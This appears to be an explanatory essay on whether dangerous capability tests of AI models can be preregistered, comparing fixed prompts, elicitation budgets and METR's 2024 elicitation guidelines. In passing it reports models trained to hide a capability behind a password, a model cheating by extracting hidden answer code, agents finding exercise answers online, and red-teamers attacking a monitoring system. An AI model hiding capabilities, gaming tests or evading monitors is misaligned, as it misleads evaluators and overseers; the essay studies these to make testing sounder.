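# Preregistered plans and adaptive elicitation in dangerous capability tests of AI models

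## Why dangerous capability tests are hard to plan in advance

A dangerous capability test checks whether an AI model can do something that would seriously endanger the public, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, breaking into a defended computer network, or doing AI research without human help. Testers seldom learn much by asking once, so they reword the instructions, give the model software tools, let it try again, sometimes train it further, and see how each change affects the result.

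Researchers who preregister a study file their methods and planned analysis with a registry before they collect any data, and then follow that plan. Clinical trials have long worked this way, and many psychologists adopted the practice in the 2010s. People disagree about whether preregistration can work for dangerous capability tests, where testers search for a capability and each step depends on the one before. The answer matters because companies and governments rely partly on these tests when deciding what to do with a model.

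### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

Developers test their own newest models, usually before release. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) also test them, as do independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. The main reason for bringing in outsiders, according to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, is that they can check a company's claims without a conflict of interest and choose for themselves which risks to look at.

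The tests vary considerably in cost. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among the AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the cheapest approach is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the company has already judged safe. A more thorough test checks for one skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as troubleshooting laboratory problems that would otherwise stop a beginner. The most elaborate tests simulate part of an attack. Novices attempt it with and without the model, and the testers measure how much the model helped.

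Dangerous capability tests mostly inform decisions about release. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks that name capabilities too risky to leave without safeguards. If a test finds one of these capabilities, the company has to add protections or reassess whether it can deploy the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the process in four steps. Evaluators work out how a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, try to get the model to do those tasks, and hold back release or further training if it can. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this process rests on an unstated assumption that a model is unlikely to be dangerous if the evaluators could not make it perform well. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how hard and how skilfully the evaluators tried.

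### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out what a model can do. The easiest kind is prompting, in which a tester rewrites the instructions, adds a few solved examples, or tells the model to reason in steps before it answers. Testers can also give the model tools. With a command line, for example, it can run its code and read any error messages. For a long task, the model also needs a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Typically, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or text.

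Repeated attempts can matter as much as clever instructions. If a model solves a task one time in ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An attacker who can tell whether an attempt worked needs only one success. Using more computation on a single answer can have a similar effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reproduces results in which one model's scores on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions rose as researchers allowed it more computation.

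Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, changes the model itself. Testers use it to teach the model a skill or the task format, and to remove refusals. A model with safety training may refuse to answer a question about a virus even when it could, and a tester who marks the refusal as a failure doesn't learn whether the model was able to answer. The Frontier Model Forum explains that some developers therefore keep low-refusal versions for testing only, because even people with modest resources can often get past refusals by other means.

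AISI uses most of these methods but admits it still has "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated actor would. Under-elicitation occurs when testers put in too little effort or skill, so the score understates what the model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would have produced.

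### Why a score shows the least a model can do

Let s(e) be the share of tasks that a model passes under elicitation method e, and let E be the set of all methods available to whoever might misuse the model. The number that matters for safety is the maximum of s(e) over E. A tester who tries one method, e₀, learns s(e₀), which may equal that maximum but can't exceed it. The difference, max s(e) − s(e₀), is the elicitation gap. Since nobody can list every method in E, the tester can't know the maximum and has only a lower bound. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the worst behaviour found in testing as a lower bound on the harm a model could do.

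How much belongs in E depends on the threat. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify a claim of adequate elicitation, because they can have advantages the public lacks, such as fine-tuning and a version of the model without safety training. For a model that might cause harm on its own, there is no human attacker to match. Evaluators would have to get close to the limit of what the model can do, and Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify a claim that they have done so.

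Passing a test sets a lower bound on a model's capability only if the pass is genuine. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected cases of false passes, including agents that found the answers to hacking exercises on blogs. Scores also come out too high when testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so AISI uses separate tasks for elicitation and testing. The paper also includes many cases where scores were too low. A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and supplying a missing tool frequently improved performance by more than 10%.

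Differences between scaffolds can be larger still. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on a benchmark of general office-assistant tasks, with three attempts at each question. For one of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy varied by as much as 28 percentage points between scaffolds. Some of that gap may be due to tools, since the simplest scaffold had a somewhat different set, and the tasks were not dangerous. Still, a gap of that size could easily move a model across a safety threshold. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, argue that a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the capability is a claim about one test configuration.

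Starace's study also illustrates why the right configuration is hard to name beforehand. A tester who had to commit to one scaffold for all five models would have been guessing. The study was preregistered, and several of its predictions failed. Starace expected more capable models to depend less on their scaffold, but on the harder questions the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from elaborate scaffolds. Starace also expected a scaffold that plans before acting to have an advantage on tasks that involve reading files, but no advantage appeared. The multi-agent scaffold beat the simple loop on the harder questions for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's.

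### The problem preregistration was made for

*Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, explains that a preregistered plan must have a time stamp and that nobody may alter it without leaving a record. Planning in private does not count, because readers could not then see which decisions the researchers made before they saw the data and which they added later.

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices in testing and analysis that researchers can make after seeing results, and that can change the conclusion. To show how much such choices can matter, they had 20 undergraduates listen either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece. By date of birth, the students who heard the Beatles came out nearly a year and a half younger than the others, a statistically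 significant difference (p = .040). The data were real and the tests were legitimate, but the freedom to choose among analyses produced an absurd result.

They then measured how often such choices produced false positives in simulated data that contained no effect. The usual convention tolerates a rate of 5%. Being free to pick between two outcome measures, or to average them, raised the rate to 9.5%. Adding ten more observations per group whenever the first test was not significant raised it to 7.7%. Combining four common freedoms raised it to 60.7%. Similarly, someone who runs 20 independent tests on pure noise has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one "significant" result.

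None of this requires dishonesty. Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguity about the right choice, combined with the researcher's wish for a significant finding. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) traces that wish to career incentives, since people with positive results get publications, grants and jobs more readily. A researcher who has committed to one analysis in advance can no longer look for a more favorable one without anyone noticing. Nosek and colleagues concede that, when they wrote, the case for preregistration was stronger in theory than in experimental evidence.

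*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) observes that the temptation to rerun an experiment is greater in AI research, where one more run takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas a psychologist has to recruit and pay another group of people. Yet AI research venues did not require preregistration when *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) argued for it.

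### When the tester would rather find nothing

A developer testing its own model may prefer a null result, meaning a test that ends without finding the dangerous capability. If the test finds the capability, the company faces extra safeguards, delay, and perhaps no release. If it finds nothing, the product ships. A psychologist who wants an effect has to keep working until one turns up, but a developer can favour a null result mostly by doing less. The team can stop after the first few prompts fail, leave the limit on text low, count refusals as failures, or skip fine-tuning.

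Testers with no stake in the outcome may also search too little because they lack time. AISI's staff can complete its lightest tier of automated tests within a few days, but AISI has low confidence that these tests reveal a model's most advanced capabilities. Whether testers search too little because of motive or haste, the expected error is to miss a capability the model has, the reverse of the false positives that worried Simmons and colleagues.

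Capability tests differ from psychology experiments in logic as well as incentives. When a psychologist reaches p = .04 on the fortieth analysis, the forty tries count against the finding, because chance alone would probably have produced something similar. Running analyses until one works is therefore malpractice. But when a model writes working attack software on the fortieth prompt, it has shown that it can, and the thirty-nine failures are only evidence of how hard the capability is to elicit. This is why trying prompts until one works is close to what a tester is hired to do. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a multiple-choice question, where forty guesses will usually include the right letter.

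So a rule that forbids changing the prompt may protect against the lesser danger but make the greater one worse. Nosek and colleagues warn that researchers can preregister a bias, for instance by planning to try different exclusion rules until a result becomes significant. A developer could similarly register one weak prompt, follow the plan exactly, and report a null result.

Plans can still be useful, because general promises to try hard are difficult to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to use prompting, fine-tuning and tools to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The reviewers gave the developer 50% on the relevant criterion because it had neither shown why its efforts were comprehensive enough nor tied them to what a real attacker would do.

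### Fifty tasks and a formatting fault

In a hypothetical case, a developer has 50 hacking tasks and a rule that ten or more passes will trigger stronger safeguards before release. The team registers a prompt and runs it, and the model fails all 50. Someone then reads the transcripts and finds that the prompt specifies a command format the scaffold doesn't recognize, so the scaffold discarded every command the model wrote. The team corrects that line of the prompt, changes nothing else, and runs the tasks again, and the model passes 15, which is enough to trigger the stronger safeguards.

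Under a strict plan that fixes the prompt word for word, the team reports 0 out of 50 and the model stays below the threshold. The team may mention the 15 as an exploratory finding, but that finding doesn't count in the decision. Nobody has cheated, but the official score reflects a clerical error. A bigger test would not have helped, because the same error would have made the model fail all 500 tasks in a test of that size.

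Suppose instead that the plan is looser and lets the team repair obvious faults, provided it logs each repair and reports both runs. The team now reports a score of 15 out of 50 alongside the original 0, explains the difference, and applies the safeguards. But the looser plan doesn't settle what counts as a fault. The model may give up on many of the remaining 35 tasks with most of its token allowance unused. That might be a defect in the prompt that a sentence of encouragement would fix, or a real limit of the model. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to separate easily fixable problems from genuine barriers. This is sound advice, but a team that would prefer a low score will tend to classify more failures as genuine barriers.

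Without a plan, the team can publish 0, or 15, or 22 after another month of work, and each figure would be accurate for some run. Readers can't tell from the 0 alone that a fault caused it, or whether anyone looked for one. If the team publishes only the 22, they also can't tell how many prompts it tried on those same 50 tasks, or how much of the increase from 15 was luck.

Similarly, in Starace's study, a software defect on the provider's side broke many of Claude Opus 4.7's runs under the two more elaborate scaffolds. The 28-point difference between scaffolds excludes these runs; counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. Starace reported both figures. The registered plan had allowed changes to prompts to repair an unambiguous defect.

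People disagree about what a plan should fix in advance. One view is that testers should fix every setting and register each prompt verbatim, as Vaccaro proposes for behavioural experiments on AI models. A second is that they should fix an elicitation budget, meaning a stated amount of effort such as tokens, attempts or working hours, along with rules for adapting and stopping, and write whatever prompts they like within those limits. A third is that they should register the best plan they can and keep a dated log of every departure from it, with the reason. A fourth is that they should report scores across the whole range of reasonable settings instead of choosing a single configuration.

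## The case for fixing prompts and settings in advance

Vaccaro gives the fullest defence of fixing every setting in advance, but for a different kind of study from dangerous capability tests. It concerns behavioural experiments, in which researchers give a language model an economic game or a moral dilemma and record what it chooses.

### Cheap runs and many choices

Vaccaro argues that researchers who run behavioural experiments on models can keep trying until they get a result they like, because each run is cheap and there are many defensible ways to set up the study. Psychologists also have many choices, but trying a hundred versions of a study would be too expensive. Engineers who score a model on a standard benchmark can rerun it for almost nothing, but they all use the same questions and metric. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) likens the search for a favourable result to p-hacking, which means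 adjusting a statistical analysis until the result counts as significant.

A researcher choosing among a dozen prompt wordings, three models, four levels of randomness and three ways of treating refusals already has 12 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 432 versions of one experiment. A paper normally reports one version or a handful, and the selection can determine the finding. Across 2,430 settings that Vaccaro simulated, the same bias appeared strongly, vanished or reversed. Readers of a paper about GPT-4 can't tell whether the researcher also tried Claude and Gemini, or went through dozens of prompts first. Machine learning researchers usually guard against this with a test set that nobody has tuned on, but Vaccaro points out that a behavioural experiment has nothing to hold out, because the experiment is itself the evaluation.

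Automated capability tests are often cheap enough that a developer that wants a low score could try forty set-ups and publish only the result from the weakest. Outsiders would see one respectable-looking test. Trials with human novices cost too much for anyone to run forty and pick one.

### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro's remedy is a registration form with a field for each of these choices. Researchers first identify the model by its exact version ("gpt-4-0125-preview", not "GPT-4") and the date of access, because a provider can change how a model behaves without changing its name. If the model's weights are public, researchers also give a fingerprint of the file and say whether anyone has compressed the weights to save memory.

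Researchers then state the sampling settings, including the temperature (which controls how random the choice of each word is), the cut-offs that rule out unlikely words, and the random seeds. They also state the limits on how much text the model may produce, how long it may run, and how many times they will retry a failed call. Vaccaro counts these limits among the choices that people can exploit, for instance by allowing more reasoning in the condition they expect to do well.

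Researchers record the prompts in full, including any background instructions and worked examples, because small changes in format can shift a model's behaviour and a paraphrase would hide those changes. If the model can look things up, they also name the documents it searches.

Researchers then state on the form how they will handle answers they can't use as they stand. For a refusal, they decide beforehand whether to drop it, retry it, fill in a value or count it as a separate category. If a second model grades the answers, they also register that model's version and instructions.

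In another field, on pilot work, researchers disclose how many prompts they went through, which models they tried, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Vaccaro sees nothing wrong with testing fifteen prompts before settling on one, but thinks readers should know, since researchers may have kept the fifteenth because it produced the pattern they expected.

In a preregistered plan, researchers label each analysis as confirmatory or exploratory. A confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis stated in advance. For each one, they name the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it. Any other analysis is exploratory, and readers should treat it as a source of ideas. Researchers also say which raw outputs and code they will share, and attest that they haven't begun collecting data.

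In Vaccaro's staged option, researchers register an initial design along with rules for changing it, and can then adapt the design as much as they like under those rules. In one example, they add 500 tokens of context (a token is a word or part of a word) if pilot accuracy falls below 20%, and switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it exceeds 90%.

Such a rule could have helped the developer with the fifty hacking tasks, whose first score was 0 because of a formatting fault in the prompt. If the plan had required the team to read the transcripts and repair rejected commands after any score below 20%, the 15 passes would have counted. But somebody would have had to foresee that sort of fault when writing the plan, because a rule that only added 500 tokens of context would not have fixed it.

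### Registering after the fact

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) doubted that preregistration would work for experiments on AI models. Horton thought a registry works for ordinary experiments because each has a substantial fixed cost, but found the benefit hard to see when "it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". Horton preferred a norm of publishing experiments that anyone can easily rerun, so that sceptics can reword a prompt and check whether the result holds. In a later version, Horton and co-authors acknowledge that researchers may try many prompts and report only the favourable results. They recommend making code public and testing many variations of the prompt.

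Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to register, because expense used to limit how much people searched and a public commitment can take its place. Vaccaro compares this to reviews of published medical studies, which researchers widely endorse registering even though the data already exist and another analysis costs almost nothing. Shared code lets others repeat the version the researchers reported, but it doesn't reveal the versions they tried and dropped. It also leaves the checking to reviewers, who are short of time.

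Vaccaro argues persuasively that a commitment is needed, but Horton's point about cost means that researchers can explore first and register the winning setup afterwards. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest people can always lie. The pilot history and the attestation at least force them to lie explicitly, and shared logs make them easier to catch.

Other researchers have looked for firmer checks. In *PREP-Eval*, a step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues suggest that evaluators show their plan to outsiders before they start. If an auditor or oversight body then requires even a minor change, any results the evaluators had already collected in secret no longer match the plan. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026), a study of models that repeat suggestions already rejected, lists the time of each registration beside the time of the first paid call to a model. One batch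 of 179 calls cost about three cents, and Horton thought registration pointless for work this cheap. The study's log of times is useful evidence, but it covers only the accounts that the researchers disclose.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, argue that ordinary registration can't protect a study of a model that is already public, because researchers could have run the study before registering it. They propose that researchers register the full procedure and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, so that nobody can tune the prompts on that model in advance. In the period they studied, the median wait for a new model would have been about ten days.

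The researchers tried the idea on two labelling tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, and the researchers assumed none were. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days of a person's meals had fewer calories, and the later day should have fewer half the time. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, the effect failed to recur on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the meals.

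Chance could account for most of the second figure. The researchers counted a false effect whenever a model picked the later day at least 53% of the time, usually over 100 pairs. A model guessing at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so roughly 69% of lucky results would fail to recur on the next model, close to the 73% observed. The protocol still filters out lucky results, which is its purpose, but the meals task provides little evidence about whether a prompt tuned on one model works on another.

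Testers of dangerous capabilities can't switch to the next model, because they need to assess the current one, but they can register their plan before they get access to it. If an outside institute files its plan while the developer is still training the model, the timing is stronger evidence than any attestation that the institute didn't fit the plan to the model's outputs. The drawback is that the institute has to choose its prompts by trying them on older models.

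### What evaluators disclose at present

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, propose a standard record for AI evaluations that covers this kind of planning. They drew 730 recommendations from 52 papers and sorted them by stage. The design stage includes an item group called "development and design preregistration", alongside the evaluation's goals, the ability it is meant to measure, the evidence that it measures that ability, and how its tasks were written. A separate stage, before execution, covers the protocol, scoring, held-out data, pilots, baselines and possible contamination (whether the model has already seen the test material). Together, these stages cover most of Vaccaro's fields.

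Ghosh and colleagues' working system is narrower than their framework. It fills in the cards automatically from leaderboards, papers and repositories, so it leaves out decisions that are seldom published, such as commitments made before a run, pilots, and repairs made partway through. They leave those to outside registries and provide a field for a link, which was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

Some evaluators may preregister even though the field is empty, because the system can collect only what others publish, and Carro and colleagues note that AISI uses preregistration in its own work. But Ghosh and colleagues found that ordinary settings are nearly as scarce. About 96% of the results lacked the limit on output length, and 94% lacked the temperature. For benchmarks in which a model acts as an agent, every result lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. In 180 cases where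 a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark, the outside evaluators supplied 17% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none. Without those settings, readers could not check results against a registered plan, even if every evaluator had one.

The need for secrecy is a further obstacle in tests of dangerous capabilities, since publishing verbatim prompts about pathogens might help the wrong people. Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to register plans privately by sharing them with a review board or a trusted third party. Evaluators could also publish a hash, a short code computed from a file of the prompts. The hash doesn't reveal the file's contents, but almost any later change to the file would produce a different hash. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding proposal for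 a hashing tool, reports that the Evaluation Cards framework mentions hashes of unpublished plans, but says that adoption is close to zero.

### Which claims a frozen prompt can support

Some safety questions concern what a model typically does. A company may want to know how often its model refuses a plainly worded request for help with a crime. To find out, the tester needs a registered set of such requests, because rewriting them until the model complies would not measure how often it refuses the plain versions.

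Freezing the prompts also helps when testers compare models, such as a new model and an older one that the company already considers safe. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) warn in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* that researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, which inflates the apparent improvement. Similarly, a developer hoping to show that its new model is no more dangerous than the last might put less work into testing the new one. Giving both models the same prompts prevents this uneven effort, but the same prompts may not suit both models equally well. Starace's results show how much one scaffold can favour one model over another, so the comparison holds only for the set-up that the testers used.

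The view is weakest for the claim with the highest stakes, that no feasible effort would bring out a dangerous capability. In the notation of the previous section, this claim is about the maximum of s(e) over every method in E. Registering a method e₀ gives a trustworthy value of s(e₀) but doesn't bring that value any closer to the maximum.

Suppose that three in ten of the prompts a competent tester might write would reveal the capability. A tester who registers one prompt without trying any first will miss the capability 70% of the time. Ten prompts chosen independently would all miss it about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Real prompts from one team resemble each other, so the gain from using ten would be smaller.

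In experiments by Thomas and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to give usable answers under any of the eleven configurations, on either task, and so contributed nothing to the results. The tasks asked only for a choice between two labels, so the settings were presumably at fault, not the model's ability. This did no harm to the study, which had other models. But a team testing only that model for a dangerous capability would have had no usable result, and a careless scoring rule would have counted the missing answers as a score of zero.

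Vaccaro acknowledges as a real limitation that any single registered set-up is arbitrary. One suggested remedy is to register a range of set-ups and a rule for combining the results, such as taking the worst case. This helps as long as the range includes a prompt that works. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to state and justify their assumption that elicitation was adequate, and registering a prompt in advance does not justify that assumption.

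Vaccaro's pilot history may be more useful here than the frozen prompt. A long record of discarded prompts is a reason to suspect a reported positive effect, but when testers report that they couldn't find a capability, it is evidence that they looked. The record has to include scores, because otherwise a developer could try fifteen prompts, register the one that did worst, and truthfully disclose that it had tried fifteen.

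### What testers can still freeze

A team that leaves its prompts open can still commit itself on much of the rest of the test.

| Part of the test | What the plan states | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The full list, with tasks for tuning kept apart from tasks for the final score | Dropping tasks after the model passes them |
| Scoring | What counts as a pass, and who or what decides | Redefining a pass after reading the transcripts |
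| Threshold | The score that triggers safeguards | Moving the line after seeing the score |
| Model version | The exact version, and whether it has had safety training | Testing a weaker or more cautious model than the one that matters |
| Exclusions | Which runs don't count, and how refusals count | Discarding inconvenient runs |

The exclusion rules need particular care. Thomas and colleagues rerun an unusable answer once and then drop it, and they discard a model if more than half its answers are unusable. That is sensible when another model will be available in ten days. In a capability test, a high rate of refusals or garbled answers means that the testers haven't yet measured the capability. Under a better rule, the test would count as inconclusive and the testers would have to fix it. Crashes also need a rule, because counting them as failures halved the largest gap between scaffolds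 in Starace's study.

Fixing the tasks in advance also locks in any mistake in choosing them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model's failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if doing the harmful thing requires the ability to do the proxy task. If the model could cause the same harm another way, the results would be falsely reassuring even if testers followed the plan exactly.

Recent studies on other subjects show that a plan like this can work. The plan for the last of three studies in *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) fixes the models, the rules for admitting benchmarks, the hypotheses and the stopping rules, and keeps the test questions sealed until after the freeze. An automated search then finds some of the prompts, with a registered rule for choosing among them. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in models' arithmetic,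 the researchers froze a separate plan for each model before running that model on the held-out data, and used what they learned from earlier models to set sensible pass marks for later ones. A testing team could do the same with a series of new models.

Hofman and colleagues offer a more general way to delay the commitment. Their protocol for predictive modelling, such as training software to predict which Titanic passengers survived, has two registrations. Before any training, researchers register the question, outcome, data, metrics and baselines. They then try whatever methods they like on the training data. After choosing one, they register it in detail, declare any changes to the original plan, and only then open the test data. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post about the protocol, says that choosing the type of model at the outset can be "needlessly restrictive".

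Six doctoral students tried the protocol, each spending 90 minutes predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to make definite commitments. One decided partway through that a different way of filling in missing answers would be better, but kept to the original method because it was in the plan. When asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, three students described going back to the test data, which would have spoiled the estimate. The exercise was too small and short to show whether the protocol improves research, but the students' answers suggest that people need some training in the protocol's purpose as well as a form to fill in.

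If capability tests used the two registrations, a team could tune its prompts freely on one set of tasks, freeze the best prompt, and run it once on another set. Tuning on the test tasks would then not inflate the score, but the score could still be far too low if the team tuned too little. On the second form, researchers report the computing budget they used, but neither form sets a minimum, so a team could fill in both correctly after tuning for only an afternoon.

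## The case for fixing the effort and leaving the prompts open

A plan can rule out stopping after a single afternoon of tuning by stating how much work the team must do. On this view, testers register an elicitation budget and leave the prompts open. The budget can include a floor, which is the effort testers must spend before a negative result counts, and a cap, beyond which testing ends. A positive result counts however little effort it took. A floor stops a developer that hopes for a low score from quitting after a few failures. A cap only limits the total effort, so a budget with a cap and no floor would still let the team stop after an afternoon.

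The main argument for this approach is that a team can set the amount of effort in advance but can't foresee which prompt will work. For example, it can commit to trying ten varied prompts without knowing which will succeed.

In an example protocol from 2024, METR aimed for an evaluation that a small team could finish in about a month on a few million dollars. It also wanted an evaluation that testers could specify in advance and outsiders could audit. But the amount of testing done in a month on that budget can vary widely, so a plan needs to specify effort in smaller units.

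### Units of effort

The easiest unit to log is tokens per attempt, the amount of text a model may read and write before the scaffold ends the run. The same allowance covers more actions in some scaffolds than in others. In ReAct, a simple scaffold that METR uses, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, another METR scaffold, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. The allowance is also only an upper limit, so a model that stops early may use little of it.

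METR's protocol ties the allowance to the difficulty of the task. The model gets computation worth at least twice what a person's labour on the task would cost. Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and tokens cost $2 per million. A task that takes the expert an hour then requires at least $200 of computation, or 100 million tokens. As tokens get cheaper, the same budget buys more of them.

Testers can also count attempts, but a plan should count distinct set-ups separately from repeats of each. A hundred more attempts with the misformatted prompt from the earlier hacking example would all have failed. Even with separate counts, a team could reach a target of 100 set-ups by changing a few words each time. The plan also has to state whether the score is the average over attempts or the share of tasks solved at least once, since the two can differ widely.

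Person-hours are meant to capture the human skill that goes into a search, but a beginner's hour counts the same as an expert's. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks in 2026 attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Two other people might have found none in the same time, so a minimum number of person-hours should also specify experience. Outsiders also can't easily check person-hours, but they can check token use against a provider's records.

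Fine-tuning effort is usually measured in steps, where each step is one update to the model's weights after it processes a batch of examples. A thousand steps on irrelevant examples may bring out less capability than a hundred on good ones, so the plan should also describe the data. It should budget fine-tuning separately because prompting can't always replace it. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide a capability unless the user gave a password, and then tried to bring it out without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. When the models were protected with a technique called circuit-breaking, only fine-tuning and training against refusals succeeded, so the other methods in the study would have produced a false null result no matter how many person-hours were spent on them.

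Days of access matter most to outside testers, who often get a model only shortly before release. Days are easy to verify, but they are a poor measure of the work done, because a team may spend half of them waiting for an account or repairing its software. The developer also sets the number of days. When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, it couldn't confidently put an upper bound on the model's capabilities in the time it had, partly because many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. If the developer's timetable makes the required minimum impossible to meet, the result should be inconclusive, since the alternative is to lower the minimum.

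### When an AI agent does the elicitation

Person-hours are a less useful measure of effort once an AI system can write the prompts, run them, read the transcripts and try again. One person who spends an hour supervising such a search may try more set-ups than a team could write in a week. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, treats this kind of automation as ordinary practice. Under the guidance, evaluators can improve prompts by hand or have a language model do it, but either way they should record what they changed in each iteration, why, and how the score moved.

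*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes one automated search for harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. The same method could be used to search for hidden capability. The researchers began with harmless tasks for agents that operate a computer. A model proposed small changes to the instructions that might lead an agent to do damage. The system ran the agent on the altered instructions and used the results to revise them again. The researchers applied the method to three agents, including Claude 4.5 Opus.

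One of the agents, OpenAI's Operator, did not reveal its reasoning, so the system could see only the agent's actions and the screen. The researchers found they needed a more capable model to interpret these runs reliably. The results of an hour of automated elicitation therefore depend on which model is used, just as they depend on the person when a human does the eliciting.

For an automated search, a more informative budget would specify the searching model's version, its instructions, the tokens it may use and the number of set-ups it must try. People would still spend hours checking its work, and the plan could set a separate minimum for those hours. Testers can register the whole search procedure without choosing any of the final prompts, so another team could run the same search and see whether it reaches a similar score. Another team can't repeat a manual search in the same way, because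 it depends on the original testers' intuition.

An automated search also tends to exploit flaws in the scoring. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If so, a search that keeps whichever prompt scores highest may select for cheating, so a person or a second model has to read the winning runs.

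### METR's 2024 guidelines

METR's protocol came with separate guidelines on elicitation, the fullest early procedure of this kind. METR wanted a score that reflects what someone could get from a model with a moderate amount of further work, without making evaluators do all of that work. Evaluators begin with basic fine-tuning and a good scaffold, which includes at least a command line and a way to manage long tasks. If they have several versions of the model or the scaffold, they use the best-performing one.

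The evaluators then tune on a development set and keep a separate test set for the final result. After each round on the development set, they read the failed runs and sort the failures into three kinds:

- A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability, and an easy fix would work on nearly any task. The model may refuse on ethical grounds, or wait for a human to confirm something when no human is there.
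- A real failure has no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a difficult technical concept, or lose track of information from earlier in the task.
- A trade-off has an easy fix that could cause trouble elsewhere. A model may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could make it careless on other tasks.

Evaluators must fix every spurious failure they find on the development set. They must also make a good-faith attempt to fix the real failures, through training or a better scaffold. For trade-offs, they can look for a general solution or patch each case as it comes up. They can stop once they have dealt with all the major types of failure or, if new ones keep appearing, the five most important causes.

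They then run the test set and keep repairing spurious failures there. METR allows them to fix the fault and rerun the task, patch it and continue the run, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. In the example of the fifty hacking tasks, the rejected commands would clearly count as spurious, and the 15 passes would count even though nobody had foreseen that fault.

Repairs at test time give evaluators some discretion, which METR restricts. If excluding or rerunning some runs significantly lowers the score, METR treats this as evidence of gaming. This rule suits a test in which the developer may prefer a low score. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set is a different warning sign, because the team may have tuned its prompts too closely to the development tasks.

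A third party then reads the transcripts of the test runs. For each failed run, the reviewer looks for an explanation and checks that the evaluators were justified in leaving the failure unfixed, for example because it was a real failure that they had tried to fix on the development set without success. This could take a lot of reading. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, and many of AISI's transcripts are equivalent to dozens of pages.

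Finally, the evaluators sign a statement that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, that they don't expect another team to raise the test score significantly, and that any safety margin they added for future improvements is large enough. METR would ideally have another team try to beat the score, and would later compare the projected performance with the model's actual performance.

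The attestation on its own is weak evidence, because a team that hardly tried can truthfully say that it knows of no easy improvement. A second team's attempt would be much better evidence, but it roughly doubles the cost, and METR suggests it only as an ideal. The limit of five causes has a similar weakness, because "the model reasons badly" could count as one cause or ten, depending on who is sorting. If new problems keep appearing as old ones are fixed, further work would probably raise the score, yet METR lets evaluators stop at that point and rely on the safety margin.

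It isn't always clear whether a failure is spurious or a trade-off. METR lists giving up with plenty of tokens left as a spurious failure, but it lists abandoning an approach too easily, without trying to fix mistakes, as a trade-off. The hacking model that quit 35 tasks early could fit either description. METR suggests that a spurious failure of this sort should recur in the same direction, and that an attentive non-expert should be able to notice and correct it. Two reviewers could apply that test separately and see how often they agree.

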